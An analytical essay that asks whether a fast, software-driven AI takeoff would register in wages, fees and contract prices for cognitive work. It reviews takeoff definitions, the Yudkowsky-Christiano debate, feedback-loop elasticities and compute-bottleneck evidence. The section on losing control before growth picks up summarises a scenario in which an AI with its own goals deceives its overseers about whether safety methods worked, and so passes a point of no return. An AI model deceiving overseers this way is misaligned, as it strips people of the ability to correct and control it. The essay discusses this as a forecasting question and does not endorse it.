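# Whether a fast AI takeoff would show up in wages and prices for human cognitive work

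## What a fast takeoff is, and what it would mean for a market to register it

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI systems go from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff would take months to a couple of years, while a slow one could take decades. Neither has happened, but some researchers think a fast one could begin within a few years because AI companies already use their own systems to help build the next ones.

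The idea of a fast takeoff goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual task could also outdo them at designing machines. He called the likely result an "intelligence explosion". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) quotes the passage and spells out a step Good left implicit, in which the process repeats and each system builds a successor that is better at building than it was.

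Writers since Good have not agreed on terms. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) compares more than two dozen publications and finds that most of their terms were coined once and never used again. Two meanings of "takeoff" matter here. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by the time from human-level AI to superintelligence: minutes to days was fast, months to years moderate, and decades to centuries slow. The AI researcher Paul Christiano's 2018 definition uses economic growth instead. In his slow takeoff, world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and any other takeoff is fast.

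A takeoff can be defined by economic output or by what AI systems can do. Under the first definition, output figures would show a takeoff, so it makes little sense to ask whether the economy could miss it. The question is open only under the second. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report mostly drafted by language models and checked by human researchers, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that the two definitions would give different answers if abilities jumped inside laboratories before anyone used them outside. From here on, "takeoff" means a rise in ability, though not at Bostrom's fastest speed. According to *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an explainer from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, few people still find an overnight explosion plausible, because experiments and training runs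 take time. People in the "faster" camp typically picture three to twelve months.

### How AI could speed up AI research

AI researchers write code, run experiments on computers, read the results and decide what to try next. AI systems now do a good deal of this. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite figures from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. AI's share of approved code there rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In March 2026, AI did 1% of the company's research and development work with people overseeing it only in broad terms, and by August it did 26%.

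A system that can do a researcher's job can do it in many copies at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to do as much work each day as 20 million researchers, with a possible tenfold error in either direction. The leading companies employ thousands. The estimate divides the roughly 10 trillion tokens OpenAI could generate in a day (tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) by the roughly 500,000 that models used in one test on runs of up to eight hours. It assumes that expert-level systems would cost about as much to run as today's, which may turn out wrong.

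Those copies would then look for better methods. A better method makes the next model smarter or able to run on less computing power, so the same computers can support a larger or more able workforce, which then looks for further improvements. Several things slow this loop: good ideas get harder to find, experiments use up computing time, some tasks are hard to automate, and a single training run can take three months or more. Whether progress speeds up anyway depends on how much further progress each improvement makes possible, a condition that economists have tried to write down and measure.

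### Software alone, or chips and customers too

A software-only intelligence explosion is a takeoff in which AI does the research and progress comes from better algorithms, data and code on roughly fixed hardware. It could be quick because a company can use an improved model to work on the next improvement almost at once, whereas new chips need factories that take years to build. Ord calls the time each round of improvement takes the generation time, and shows that growth cannot approach infinity by a fixed date unless the generation time shrinks rapidly toward zero.

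In the hardware loop, a chip runs an AI system that does paid work, the revenue buys more chips, and those run more AI. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run and earns $20 or even $200 an hour by doing a knowledge worker's job. Robots that build factories and more robots would extend the loop to physical goods. People who put most weight on these loops expect an acceleration spread over five to twenty years.

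The hardware loop is funded by revenue, so AI has to sell widely, often in competition with human workers, before the loop can run. A software loop needs no new customers as long as the company can pay for the computers it has. 80,000 Hours can therefore describe a scenario in which ten million digital researchers work in a datacenter while daily life looks much as before, and less than a year later there are 300 million smarter-than-human systems. These numbers are illustrative.

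A takeoff might also require AI to be widely used so that it can learn. Chan and colleagues note that in AI research, an agent can test a change and see right away whether it helped. Progress in a field such as biology may depend on slower and more expensive feedback from the real world. If most human skills are more like biology in this respect, AI would have to work in many ordinary workplaces before it became generally superhuman, and employers and workers would have plenty of time to notice.

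### Onset

Onset is the moment when AI progress starts to speed itself up without growth in human labor or computing power. The definition is based on what Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call self-sustaining acceleration in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They avoided the better-known phrase "recursive self-improvement" because people use it in different ways, as two of them explain in a note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Some use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, some only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and some only for AI that develops its successor with no human help.

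Rapid AI progress does not by itself show that a takeoff has begun. AI has improved quickly for years while companies bought more chips and hired more people, and that could continue without the loop ever sustaining itself. Full automation of research would not prove onset either, since ideas could get harder to find faster than the machines got better at finding them. A clean test would be to freeze a company's staff and computers and see whether progress still sped up. No company will do that, so people have to infer onset from messier data. Chan and colleagues concede in an endnote that pinning down an intelligence explosion precisely "is tricky and remains an area for future work."

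Evidence available in September 2026 suggested that a fast takeoff had not begun. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough to start one, though the loops appeared to be getting stronger. Chan and colleagues reach much the same conclusion, but they rely on that calculation, so the two count as one piece of evidence. METR's note describes the calibration as "very loose and meant to be a first draft."

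Even good data might not give a clear date for the start of a takeoff. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) opens with a curve of ever-faster growth that von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted in 1960 to two thousand years of world population. The curve ran to infinity on 13 November 2026. In October 2026, a month before that date, the actual population was far below the curve. The paper also points out that the standard equation for such growth does not show how early an observer could distinguish acceleration from steady exponential growth. People, including those inside the companies, may well agree on when a takeoff began only afterwards.

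### Cognitive services and their prices

Cognitive services are mental work that people sell, such as programming, translation, legal advice, accounting and customer support. Their prices take several forms. A salary covers a year of someone's time, and employers usually review it once a year. An hourly rate covers shorter periods, and a freelancer can quote the next client a different one. A project fee covers a result, such as a translated manual, however long the work takes. Under a multi-year contract, a company might outsource its whole support desk at a price that the two sides set on signing or tie to a formula.

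The same change in the work can show up as different changes in price, depending on how the work is billed and which price is tracked. A hypothetical lawyer charges $300 an hour and takes ten hours to review a contract, so the client pays $3,000. With AI, the review takes four hours. If the lawyer bills by the hour, the client now pays $1,200 and the hourly rate stays the same. If the lawyer charges a fixed fee of $3,000, the client saves nothing and the lawyer earns $750 an hour. Statistics on hourly rates would show no change in the first case and a jump in the second, while statistics on the cost of a contract review would show a 60% fall in the first and no change in the second.

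### What counts as registering a takeoff

A market registers a takeoff when a figure that outsiders can observe, such as a price, the amount of work bought or the number of people hired, departs from the path it would have followed if AI had kept improving at its earlier pace. The departure must also be large and early enough for an outsider to tell it from normal variation while the takeoff is still under way.

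The comparison is with steady AI progress, not a world without AI, because ordinary chatbots may push down translators' fees whether or not a fast takeoff is under way.

Prices, quantities and hiring need not move together. Suppose a company with 100 support agents stops replacing those who leave. A year later it has 70 agents on the same pay. Hiring has stopped and the company buys 30% less human work, but someone looking only at wages would see no change. Wages could also rise. 80,000 Hours expects this in the early stages of mass automation, as the tasks that AI cannot yet do become bottlenecks.

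A market's reaction can be real but too small to distinguish reliably from chance. The trade news site TechInformed reported on an Anthropic study of occupations exposed to AI, meaning those whose tasks AI can take on. In the study, the rate at which people found jobs in those occupations was 14% lower after ChatGPT's release than in 2022. The result was barely statistically significant, and people might have stayed in their old jobs, taken different ones or gone back to school.

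*Tracking the economic singularity*, from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, offers one way to separate movement from noise. It follows twelve economic series for signs of an AI-driven transformation. For each series, the lab fits a trend to data up to 2019, simulates the range of values that normal variation could produce afterwards, and checks where the latest figures fall in that range. Figures at or above the 95th percentile count as strong evidence of transformation, those from the 80th to the 95th as mild evidence, and those at or below the 20th as contradictory evidence. On July 1, 2026, two series showed strong evidence, four showed mild evidence and six were neutral, and the lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation."

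The two strong grades went to the share of income received by owners of capital and to the share of software and research in business assets. Both had been rising for years and kept rising. The method counts a continuing trend as evidence, so a series can earn the top grade without any break in its trend. None of the twelve series measures a wage or a fee.

A reaction can also come too late. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) include a labor market dashboard, built with the research arm of the payroll company ADP, that the lab updates monthly. That is quick for labor statistics, but a six-month takeoff would produce about six readings, and an analyst would want several before calling a dip a trend.

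### Leading, lagging and uninformative signs

A leading sign of a takeoff changes before the takeoff begins, a lagging sign changes after it begins, and an uninformative sign changes the same way whether or not a takeoff is under way. A falling barometer is a leading sign of rain, and puddles are a lagging one. Streetlights are uninformative because they come on at dusk regardless of the weather.

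An uninformative sign can therefore move a great deal. What counts is how much likelier the movement is with a takeoff than without one. Suppose an observer puts the chance that a takeoff is under way at 10%, and then translators' fees drop sharply. If such a drop were three times as likely in a takeoff as under steady progress, the observer should raise that 10% to 25%. If it were equally likely either way, 10% is still the right number. (The figures are illustrative.)

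A lagging sign can still be useful. If a takeoff began in January and AI became far superhuman in December, a fall in fees in April would come three months after the start but leave eight months to act.

Wages could give an early sign of a recession and still lag a takeoff. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), a stress test of how rapid AI adoption could damage the economy, ranks its predictions by how soon they should become visible, and slower wage growth in exposed jobs is among the first. But growth in AI ability comes earlier in the paper's causal chain. The paper's evidence for the wage prediction is that wages in exposed occupations grew more slowly between 2019 and 2023. Most of that period came before ChatGPT, and something else may explain the gap.

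Most candidate leading signs of a takeoff lie inside AI companies. Sarma and colleagues single out how much AI is speeding up AI research. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a set of interviews, coding ability was the most concrete near-term milestone that researchers named. Two interviewees said they would watch for companies keeping their models to themselves for a competitive edge, though outsiders might struggle to see this.

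### The question, and who needs the answer

If AI progress began to speed itself up inside the AI companies, wages, fees and contract prices for cognitive work elsewhere might change soon enough and distinctively enough for an outsider to notice, or they might stay flat until late in the takeoff. The argument that they would stay flat depends on what AI learns first, what its developers choose to sell and how slowly buyers and employers adjust.

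Outsiders, meaning governments, researchers, investors and anyone who sells cognitive work for a living, cannot get the best evidence of a takeoff. Chan and colleagues warn that much of the relevant data exists only within the companies and that substantial automation "could occur without external visibility". Some companies publish figures voluntarily, but the coverage is patchy. Outsiders can, however, collect data on pay and prices themselves. If pay and prices change before a takeoff, they provide an early warning that is easy to obtain. If they change only after one has begun, a year of calm wage data is no reassurance. If they are uninformative, a slump in programmers' pay is no reason to think a takeoff has begun.

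Governments may be tempted to rely on this kind of data anyway. Sarma and colleagues recommend that security policy respond to what AI systems have shown they can do, and that policy on jobs and training respond to effects such as displacement and falling wages. They admit that their advice on jobs and training assumes disruption spread over years. They also note that unemployment insurance, retraining capacity and portable benefits take years of legislative and administrative work to build, so a government that waited for the wage data would start that work in the middle of the disruption.

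## The argument that prices would stay flat until late

The argument for flat prices grew out of a dispute about economic growth. The dispute centered on Paul Christiano's 2018 test for a slow takeoff, which is that world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, points out that older definitions left it unclear when a takeoff had happened. Christiano's test needs only output statistics. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and the world economy usually grows at about 3%.

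Christiano expected a slow takeoff because a weaker version of a technology is usually easier to build than the full one. He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a very powerful one, and people will put it to use. That AI might not double output in a year, but it could raise annual growth to, say, 50%, and he thought it would arrive years before the stronger one. He accepted that things would move very fast once AI was superintelligent, meaning far better than people at nearly everything, but he thought AI would change the world sooner, while it was still fairly weak.

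Even then, output could look nearly normal until a few years before the end. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* assumes that AI can replace human work perfectly, so that total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output starts that year equal to human output, since the total then goes from 2 to 4 times human output. Four years before that, AI output was only 1/81 of human output. The total therefore nearly doubled over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output completes the doubling, so this takeoff counts as slow. But most of the growth comes at the end. AI adds about 2% to output in the first of the four years, 7% in the second, 20% in the third and 50% in the fourth. If AI output grew much faster than threefold a year, the one-year doubling would come first and the takeoff would be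 fast.

### Why output might stay on trend

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected Christiano's view in a written debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He expected economic growth to stay at around 5% a year until a superintelligent AI killed everyone.

Yudkowsky granted that weaker systems come first, but denied that a system with 95% of the final technology must have even 10% of the effect. In a nuclear pile, each splitting atom sets off others. The reaction dies out if each atom sets off 0.999 others on average and keeps growing if it sets off 1.001, though the two piles have almost the same design. Similarly, chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that humans have, but they have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon.

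He also argued that regulation and slow industries would keep weaker AI from showing up in the growth figures. He said scientists could already design a vaccine in a day but getting permission to sell it took years, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change very little. He thought the same of aircraft, medical technology and houses, and blamed regulation for most of their cost. In his view, an AI could not raise world output until it was powerful enough to get around governments, and by then it would be powerful enough to end the world. He expected the decisive system to be a research prototype, well ahead of anything on sale.

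Christiano answered that there was plenty of room to improve factories, solar panels, robots, chips, mining equipment and power lines, and that it was unlikely every country would refuse to build them. Later in the exchange with Yudkowsky, he predicted that coding assistants would gradually get less bad and would greatly speed up programming well before a takeoff. He did expect the final stage to be fast. Once AI had doubled the speed of the whole field of AI research, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three.

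Events since 2021 have not settled the matter. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at an annual rate of about $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. Christiano had said that AI revenue could reach a few hundred billion dollars a year fairly smoothly, and would probably be in the trillions before the end. Yudkowsky replied that his model more or less ruled out the trillions. The whole generative AI market is near $200 billion, or around a thousandth of the world economy, which is still well short of the trillions they disagreed about. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab finds output growth near its historical average and no break in productivity growth, which fits Yudkowsky's view and does not contradict Christiano's.

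The two companies' combined revenue tripled in 2024 and grew more than fourfold in 2025. By the simple calculation above, AI output growing that fast would put a takeoff at or beyond the border between slow and fast. But revenue is only a rough stand-in for output, and few industries keep up such growth. You and Bye calculate that another six years of tripling would make AI as large as today's world economy, which they don't consider a reasonable forecast.

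### Losing control before growth picks up

Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that growth was the wrong thing to watch. He cared about the point of no return, the day when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. That day might pass quietly, because an AI with its own goals would not need an army if it could persuade the people in charge that its developers' safety methods had worked.

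AI progress would cause both the point of no return and faster growth, but through different abilities and after different delays. Kokotajlo saw no reason to expect the two to arrive together, and in several of his scenarios growth comes later. New abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. An AI that costs $1 million a day to run could be the power behind a political faction, but it would have to become cheaper than workers before it could replace them across the economy. Faster growth may also require new products, new factories and long competition with established companies that have already paid for their equipment. Rival powers might keep most of their AI research off the market. If research tools improve fast enough, far more dangerous tools may exist by the time the early ones have raised growth above 3%.

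Kokotajlo found a precedent in European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world output was still on the path it had followed since antiquity, and growth did not really pick up until around 1850. He warned against relying heavily on the analogy and called his arguments inconclusive. The point of no return could also come just as growth picks up, or years afterwards. He concluded that growth is only loosely connected to what matters, which is a weaker claim than saying that growth always comes late. He later added Yudkowsky's point about red tape to the forum version, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*.

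His objection does not cover every market figure. You and Bye note that the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, has proposed a model relating AI companies' revenue to the automation of coding and AI research.

Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy also separates what AI can do from its effect on output. Davidson decided against measuring takeoff by how long economic growth takes to rise from 5% to 30% a year, because AI's abilities might grow explosively while bottlenecks held output back. Instead he estimated the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could readily automate all of them. The median was about three years. "Readily" means that an organization would profit from the necessary changes and could make them within a year if it made them a priority. The model leaves out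 the lag between developing an AI and deploying it, so a task can count as automatable while customers are still paying the old price for it.

### From output to prices

This argument leaves open what would happen to the price of cognitive work. Yudkowsky's slow industries mostly make physical things or need official approval, while a translation or a piece of code needs no factory and often no permit. He conceded that a company might sell a superhuman translator for six months and make a lot of money, since translation is not heavily regulated, but said world output still would not double. In that scenario, human translators could lose most of their income while output stayed on trend.

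*Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* raises the same problem with an older example, the replacement of typists by computers. Output figures did not show that change, and the obvious places to look for it are typists' pay and the number of typing jobs. Anyone who thinks prices would stay flat therefore has to explain why even the work most exposed to AI would keep selling for much the same price during a takeoff.

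### The premises

The argument about prices has five premises:

1. AI can improve itself through software alone, inside a few companies and on computers they already have.
2. The skills that improve first are not the ones most buyers pay for.
3. The companies keep their best models, and much of their computing power, for their own use.
4. Buyers are slow to adopt the models that the companies do release, and licensing rules keep AI out of some work altogether.
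5. Wages, fees and contract prices react slowly even to AI that buyers have adopted.

The conclusion is that prices for human cognitive work stay flat until late in the takeoff, or until it ends. "Flat" again means flat compared with what prices would be under steady AI progress, so a fee that was already falling can count as flat.

Premise 1 is the software-only intelligence explosion. In Cunningham and colleagues' model of a feedback loop that runs only through better algorithms, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration does not depend on sales or economic output. Davidson's best guess was that AI would take less than a year to go from matching professionals at nearly all cognitive tasks to far surpassing them, because it would multiply research effort on software more than tenfold. One objection is that better algorithms come partly from experiments, and a fixed stock of chips can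 run only a limited number of them.

Premise 2 depends on the difference between narrow capabilities, which help improve AI itself, and broad ones, which produce value in the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues show that narrow capabilities could accelerate while broad ones do not. But programming is a narrow capability and also one of the main things AI companies sell, and some researchers doubt that AI research is any easier to automate than other jobs.

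The argument for premise 3 is that a company gains by using its best model on its own research before selling it, and that computers busy with research cannot serve customers. Yudkowsky gives the example of an unsold prototype, and Kokotajlo gives the example of rival powers that hoard their technology. But a company that holds back its best model gives up revenue that could pay for more chips and leaves customers to its competitors.

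Premise 4, slow adoption, covers both Yudkowsky's example of vaccines and Kokotajlo's example of established companies. Firms have to reorganize work before AI saves them money, and in fields such as law and medicine the rules may require a licensed person to do the work or sign off on it. But many services don't require a licence, and a freelancer can start using a new model the day it comes out.

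As for premise 5, annual pay reviews and multi-year contracts can keep prices unchanged after costs have fallen, and a supplier can keep the saving, like the lawyer on a fixed fee. But some prices change before the events that affect them, because people act on what they expect. This is one reason the Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks real interest rates for signs of an AI-driven boom.

### How the premises fit together

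The software premise sets how short the takeoff is. Each of the others adds a delay between the start of the takeoff and a change in price. For any one service, the price stays flat throughout if

skill delay + release delay + adoption delay + price delay > length of the takeoff.

If a takeoff lasted nine months and each of four delays lasted three, no single delay would be long enough to hide it, but together they would last a year. These figures are illustrative, and the real delays have to be established from evidence. In a case like this, refuting one premise does not necessarily refute the conclusion, because the remaining delays may still be long enough. The length of the takeoff matters just as much. Almost any delay would hide a takeoff that lasted a few days, but during a five-year takeoff even a three-year contract would come up for renewal.

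Prices staying flat until late is a slightly weaker claim than prices staying flat throughout. If the delays added up to eight months in that nine-month takeoff, prices would move with one month left. An outsider would have little time to notice and even less to respond, so the argument would still hold for most practical purposes.

The inequality has to hold for every cognitive service that outsiders can observe, because the first price or hiring figure to move would reveal a takeoff. A critic therefore needs only one service for which all four delays are short, and evidence that most services are slow does not answer this objection. Freelance programming might be such a service. AI companies work hard on the skill, nobody needs a licence, and a freelancer can quote a new price for the next job. If the release delay were also short, programmers' rates could reveal a takeoff while lawyers'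 salaries stayed where they were.

The delays may also overlap. A firm that already uses one model can often switch to its successor without reorganizing again, and a client who expects better AI next year can ask for a shorter contract now. If the delays do overlap, adding them together would overstate how long prices stay flat.

The inequality also assumes that slow markets do not slow the takeoff. This is why the argument needs the software premise, that AI can improve itself on computers the companies already have. If a takeoff depended on the hardware loop, which requires revenue, slow adoption would delay the takeoff and give prices more time to move before it ended.

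## How AI research can speed up while the economy does not

The second premise in the argument for flat prices is that AI could become much better at improving AI without becoming much better at most of the work people pay for. Cunningham and colleagues modeled this idea as a chain of quantities, each affecting the next. The strength of each link is its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1% and everything else stays the same. If 1% more fertilizer raises a harvest by 0.3%, the elasticity is 0.3. For bigger changes the elasticity acts as an exponent, so doubling the fertilizer would multiply the harvest by 2^0.3, or about 1.2.

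### From better algorithms to better AI and back

The model begins with algorithmic efficiency. An algorithm is twice as efficient as another if it trains an AI to the same level with half the computing power. The computing power needed to train an AI to the level of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had fallen by a factor of about 700 by 2026.

Researchers build on existing algorithms, but they also use up the easy discoveries. Cunningham and colleagues call the net effect the self-feedback loop. If its elasticity is 0.5, then when efficiency doubles, the amount researchers add to it each year grows only 1.4-fold, so the percentage growth rate falls. The rate stays steady only if the elasticity is exactly 1. Economists have found elasticities well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, and those industries have needed more and more researchers to keep growing steadily.

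AI adds a second loop. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of the elasticities along it. If a 1% gain in efficiency makes AI 2% more capable, and each 1% of extra capability speeds up algorithmic improvement by 0.3%, the loop has a strength of 0.6. Together the two loops come to 1.1, and progress speeds up even with the same researchers and the same computers. This is the condition for onset: the strengths of the loops must add up to more than 1. (These strengths, and those in the examples below, are illustrative.)

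A total just above 1 does not make a takeoff fast. If algorithmic efficiency starts out tripling every year, a 100-fold gain would take 4.2 years at a constant pace, about 3.4 years with a total of 1.1, and about 1.6 years with a total of 1.5. If the total stayed above 1 forever, efficiency in the model would reach infinity in finite time, about nine years at a total of 1.1. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally, since something outside the model would stop the growth first.

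The total may also drop back below 1 if AI is good at improving only some of the algorithms that go into a model. Suppose training has two stages that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that stage's computing needs to zero, training would still use half as much computing power as before, so efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues expect this unevenness to cause "growth spurts", which end once the parts that AI cannot improve use most of the computing power. Natural limits have the same effect, since code that already runs at 50% of its best possible efficiency can only become twice as efficient.

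### Narrow and broad capabilities

Only narrow capabilities, the ones that help to improve AI itself, enter the condition for onset. The loop does not need AI that can run a support desk or advise a client. Whether broad capabilities accelerate too depends on how much they gain from each improvement in algorithms, and this can change. Better algorithms might help with everything at first and later help mainly with tasks that a computer can check, because other skills need data that better algorithms do not supply. The superelasticity measures this change. It is the percentage by which the link from algorithms to broad capabilities strengthens or weakens when efficiency rises by 1%. If it is zero, broad capabilities accelerate whenever research does. If it is negative, they have a higher bar to clear:

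- Research accelerates if self-loop + narrow loop > 1.
- Broad capabilities accelerate if self-loop + narrow loop + superelasticity > 1.

With the same self-loop of 0.5 and narrow loop of 0.6, research has a total of 1.1, so it accelerates. Adding a superelasticity of −0.3 gives broad capabilities a total of 0.8, so their growth slows. Each growth rate is proportional to efficiency raised to the power of its total minus 1. After a 100-fold gain in efficiency, algorithms improve 100^0.1 times as fast as at the start, or about 1.6 times, while broad capabilities grow 100^−0.2 times as fast, or about 0.4 times.

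Broad capabilities are still rising in this example, so prices could move. If broad capabilities at first doubled whenever algorithmic efficiency doubled, they would be about 12 times higher by the time efficiency had risen 100-fold. That could be enough for AI to take over a lot of paid work, but it would be hard to recognize as a takeoff. Broad capabilities would fall behind their earlier trend, so observers might conclude that progress was slowing down just as research inside the companies sped up.

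Nobody has measured the superelasticity of broad capabilities, but some indirect evidence suggests it is near zero. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many AI tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Over many orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model has gone with roughly the same gain in points. If better algorithms work like extra computing power, they should keep helping just as much. Cunningham and colleagues therefore guess that the superelasticity is close to zero for capabilities measured this way. But tests tend to use questions with clear answers, so the index may track narrow capabilities better than broad ones.

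Cunningham and colleagues also call their clean split between narrow and broad progress "a strong simplification". Narrow progress would probably reach much of mathematics as well as programming, and it can also spill over into broad progress. An AI working only to raise test scores might discover a way for models to learn from very few examples and to keep learning after release. Such a model might learn a trade on the job, and the shortage of data that had held back broad capabilities would matter much less. The superelasticity could then turn positive, and broad capabilities would accelerate more strongly than the research that produced them.

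### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

To check whether onset had already happened, Cunningham and colleagues rewrote the condition as a product of three numbers that has to exceed 1. The first is the return on research, meaning how fast algorithms improve compared with how fast companies add researchers and computing power. Both have roughly tripled each year, so this number is about 1. The second is the effect of algorithmic efficiency on capabilities, which they put at 6.5, so a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points on the Epoch index. The third is the effect of one extra index point on research productivity, which has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%, for the product to exceed 1.

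Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. By this calculation, Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

The gain per point is unknown, so Cunningham and colleagues estimated an average from two dates. In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet alongside its coding tool, Claude Code. Studies at the time had not shown that AI made engineers faster, and one found that it slowed them down. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9% per point, compounded. For the average to reach 15%, staff would have had to become about nine times as productive.

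The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also covers only the work that people do, while research needs computing power as well. On the other hand, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect of each point is growing. As an illustration, suppose staff productivity rose by a factor of 1.5 over the first ten points and by a further factor of 2.7 over the last six. The gain per point would then have risen from about 4% to about 18%, which is over the threshold.

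The threshold is also uncertain. It is based on algorithmic efficiency tripling each year, but Anson Ho of Epoch AI has estimated a tenfold yearly gain across all stages of development. With that figure, the threshold falls to about 7%, and a 9% gain would exceed it. Faster growth in research inputs would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research inputs were growing tenfold a year, the threshold would be about 32%.

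A second estimate, built from other figures in the same paper, is lower. Older data suggest that one extra point on the index is worth about as much as running 15% to 35% more copies of the AI. Extra copies speed up research only in proportion to the share of the research budget spent on running AI. Even at the top of that range, that share would have to be about half for one extra point to speed up research by 15%, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low.

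Two of the paper's authors wrote in their note for METR that they could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. That estimate is consistent with a strengthening loop but does not prove the loop can sustain itself.

A newer calibration puts the loop almost exactly at the threshold for sustaining itself. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) finds that two things must grow fast enough, the number of research tasks AI can do and the amount of work each chip gets through on those tasks. If AI takes on too few new tasks, research has to wait for people to do the rest, and if it works no faster, the same chips have to cover more work. On a scale where 1 is the threshold, Tadepalli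 estimates growth in tasks at 3.45 and growth in efficiency at 1.07. The loop sustained itself in 49% of 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability because the ranges are so uncertain. Published estimates of efficiency growth alone differ by about a factor of ten.

Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. But Ord points out that a model built on computing efficiency describes an explosion in the amount of AI labor more than an explosion in intelligence. This matters for prices because more of the same AI labor would cut the cost of work that AI can already do, while smarter AI could also lower the price of work that AI cannot yet do.

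### Whether the computers would run short

One of the strongest objections to a software-only explosion, according to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), is that progress may stall for lack of computing power to run experiments. Tadepalli's model leaves out these experiments, so it cannot show whether the objection is right.

How much AI can speed up AI research on its own depends mainly on whether more thinking can replace more experiments. A large AI workforce might choose its experiments more carefully, or learn from small ones what used to take big ones. Thinking and computing power would then be what economists call substitutes, and AI could keep speeding up research on chips the company already had. If every good idea still needed a big test, the two would be complements, and millions of digital researchers would have to wait for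 the same chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that in this case a software-only explosion could happen only if each discovery made the next one much easier. But then a fixed number of human researchers could have set off the explosion without AI, which they find fairly implausible.

To find out which case holds, Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. This elasticity measures how far companies shift from researchers to computing power when computing power becomes relatively cheaper. Above 1 the two are substitutes, and below 1 they are complements. Computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay over the decade, and the companies bought so much more of it per researcher that the estimate was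 2.58.

Whitfill and Wu then measured computing power by the number of near-full-size experiments a company could afford. Leading models had grown so much that the price of one such experiment rose faster than researchers' pay, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on experiments. By this measure, the estimate of how well researchers can substitute for computing power was about zero, as it would be if adding researchers were useless without more experiments.

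So data from the same companies and years support opposite answers. The data include only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for experiments as for training its main models. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024. Assuming the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, both results could be wrong.

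Whether a fast takeoff is likely once AI does all the research depends on the returns to research effort, since progress accelerates only if they are above 1. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's 2025 article *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. If returns stayed that high and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. By the same article's estimates, returns would be about three times lower, and below 1, if computing power made up about two-thirds of research input. Progress would then fade.

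The objection has some support, because much of the progress in algorithms so far has come from methods that help most in very large training runs. A company with a fixed stock of chips might therefore invent better methods that it could not use. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this may not last, because companies looked for methods suited to large runs only while they kept buying more chips. Without more chips, they would have reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, as university laboratories already do. Chan and colleagues, who call the evidence on computing power mixed, add that researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments.

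### When the loop runs through sales

If software improvements alone cannot sustain the takeoff, it also needs revenue to buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues add this to their model as an economic loop, which can run through the output of the whole economy or the revenue of a single AI company. A growing economy also generates more data for training.

When the condition for acceleration includes both the research loop and the economic loop, their strengths add. If the research loop has a strength of 0.8 and the economic loop 0.3, neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but their combined strength of 1.1 could. This kind of takeoff could not start unless AI sold well, so the market for cognitive services would have a chance to react before it began.

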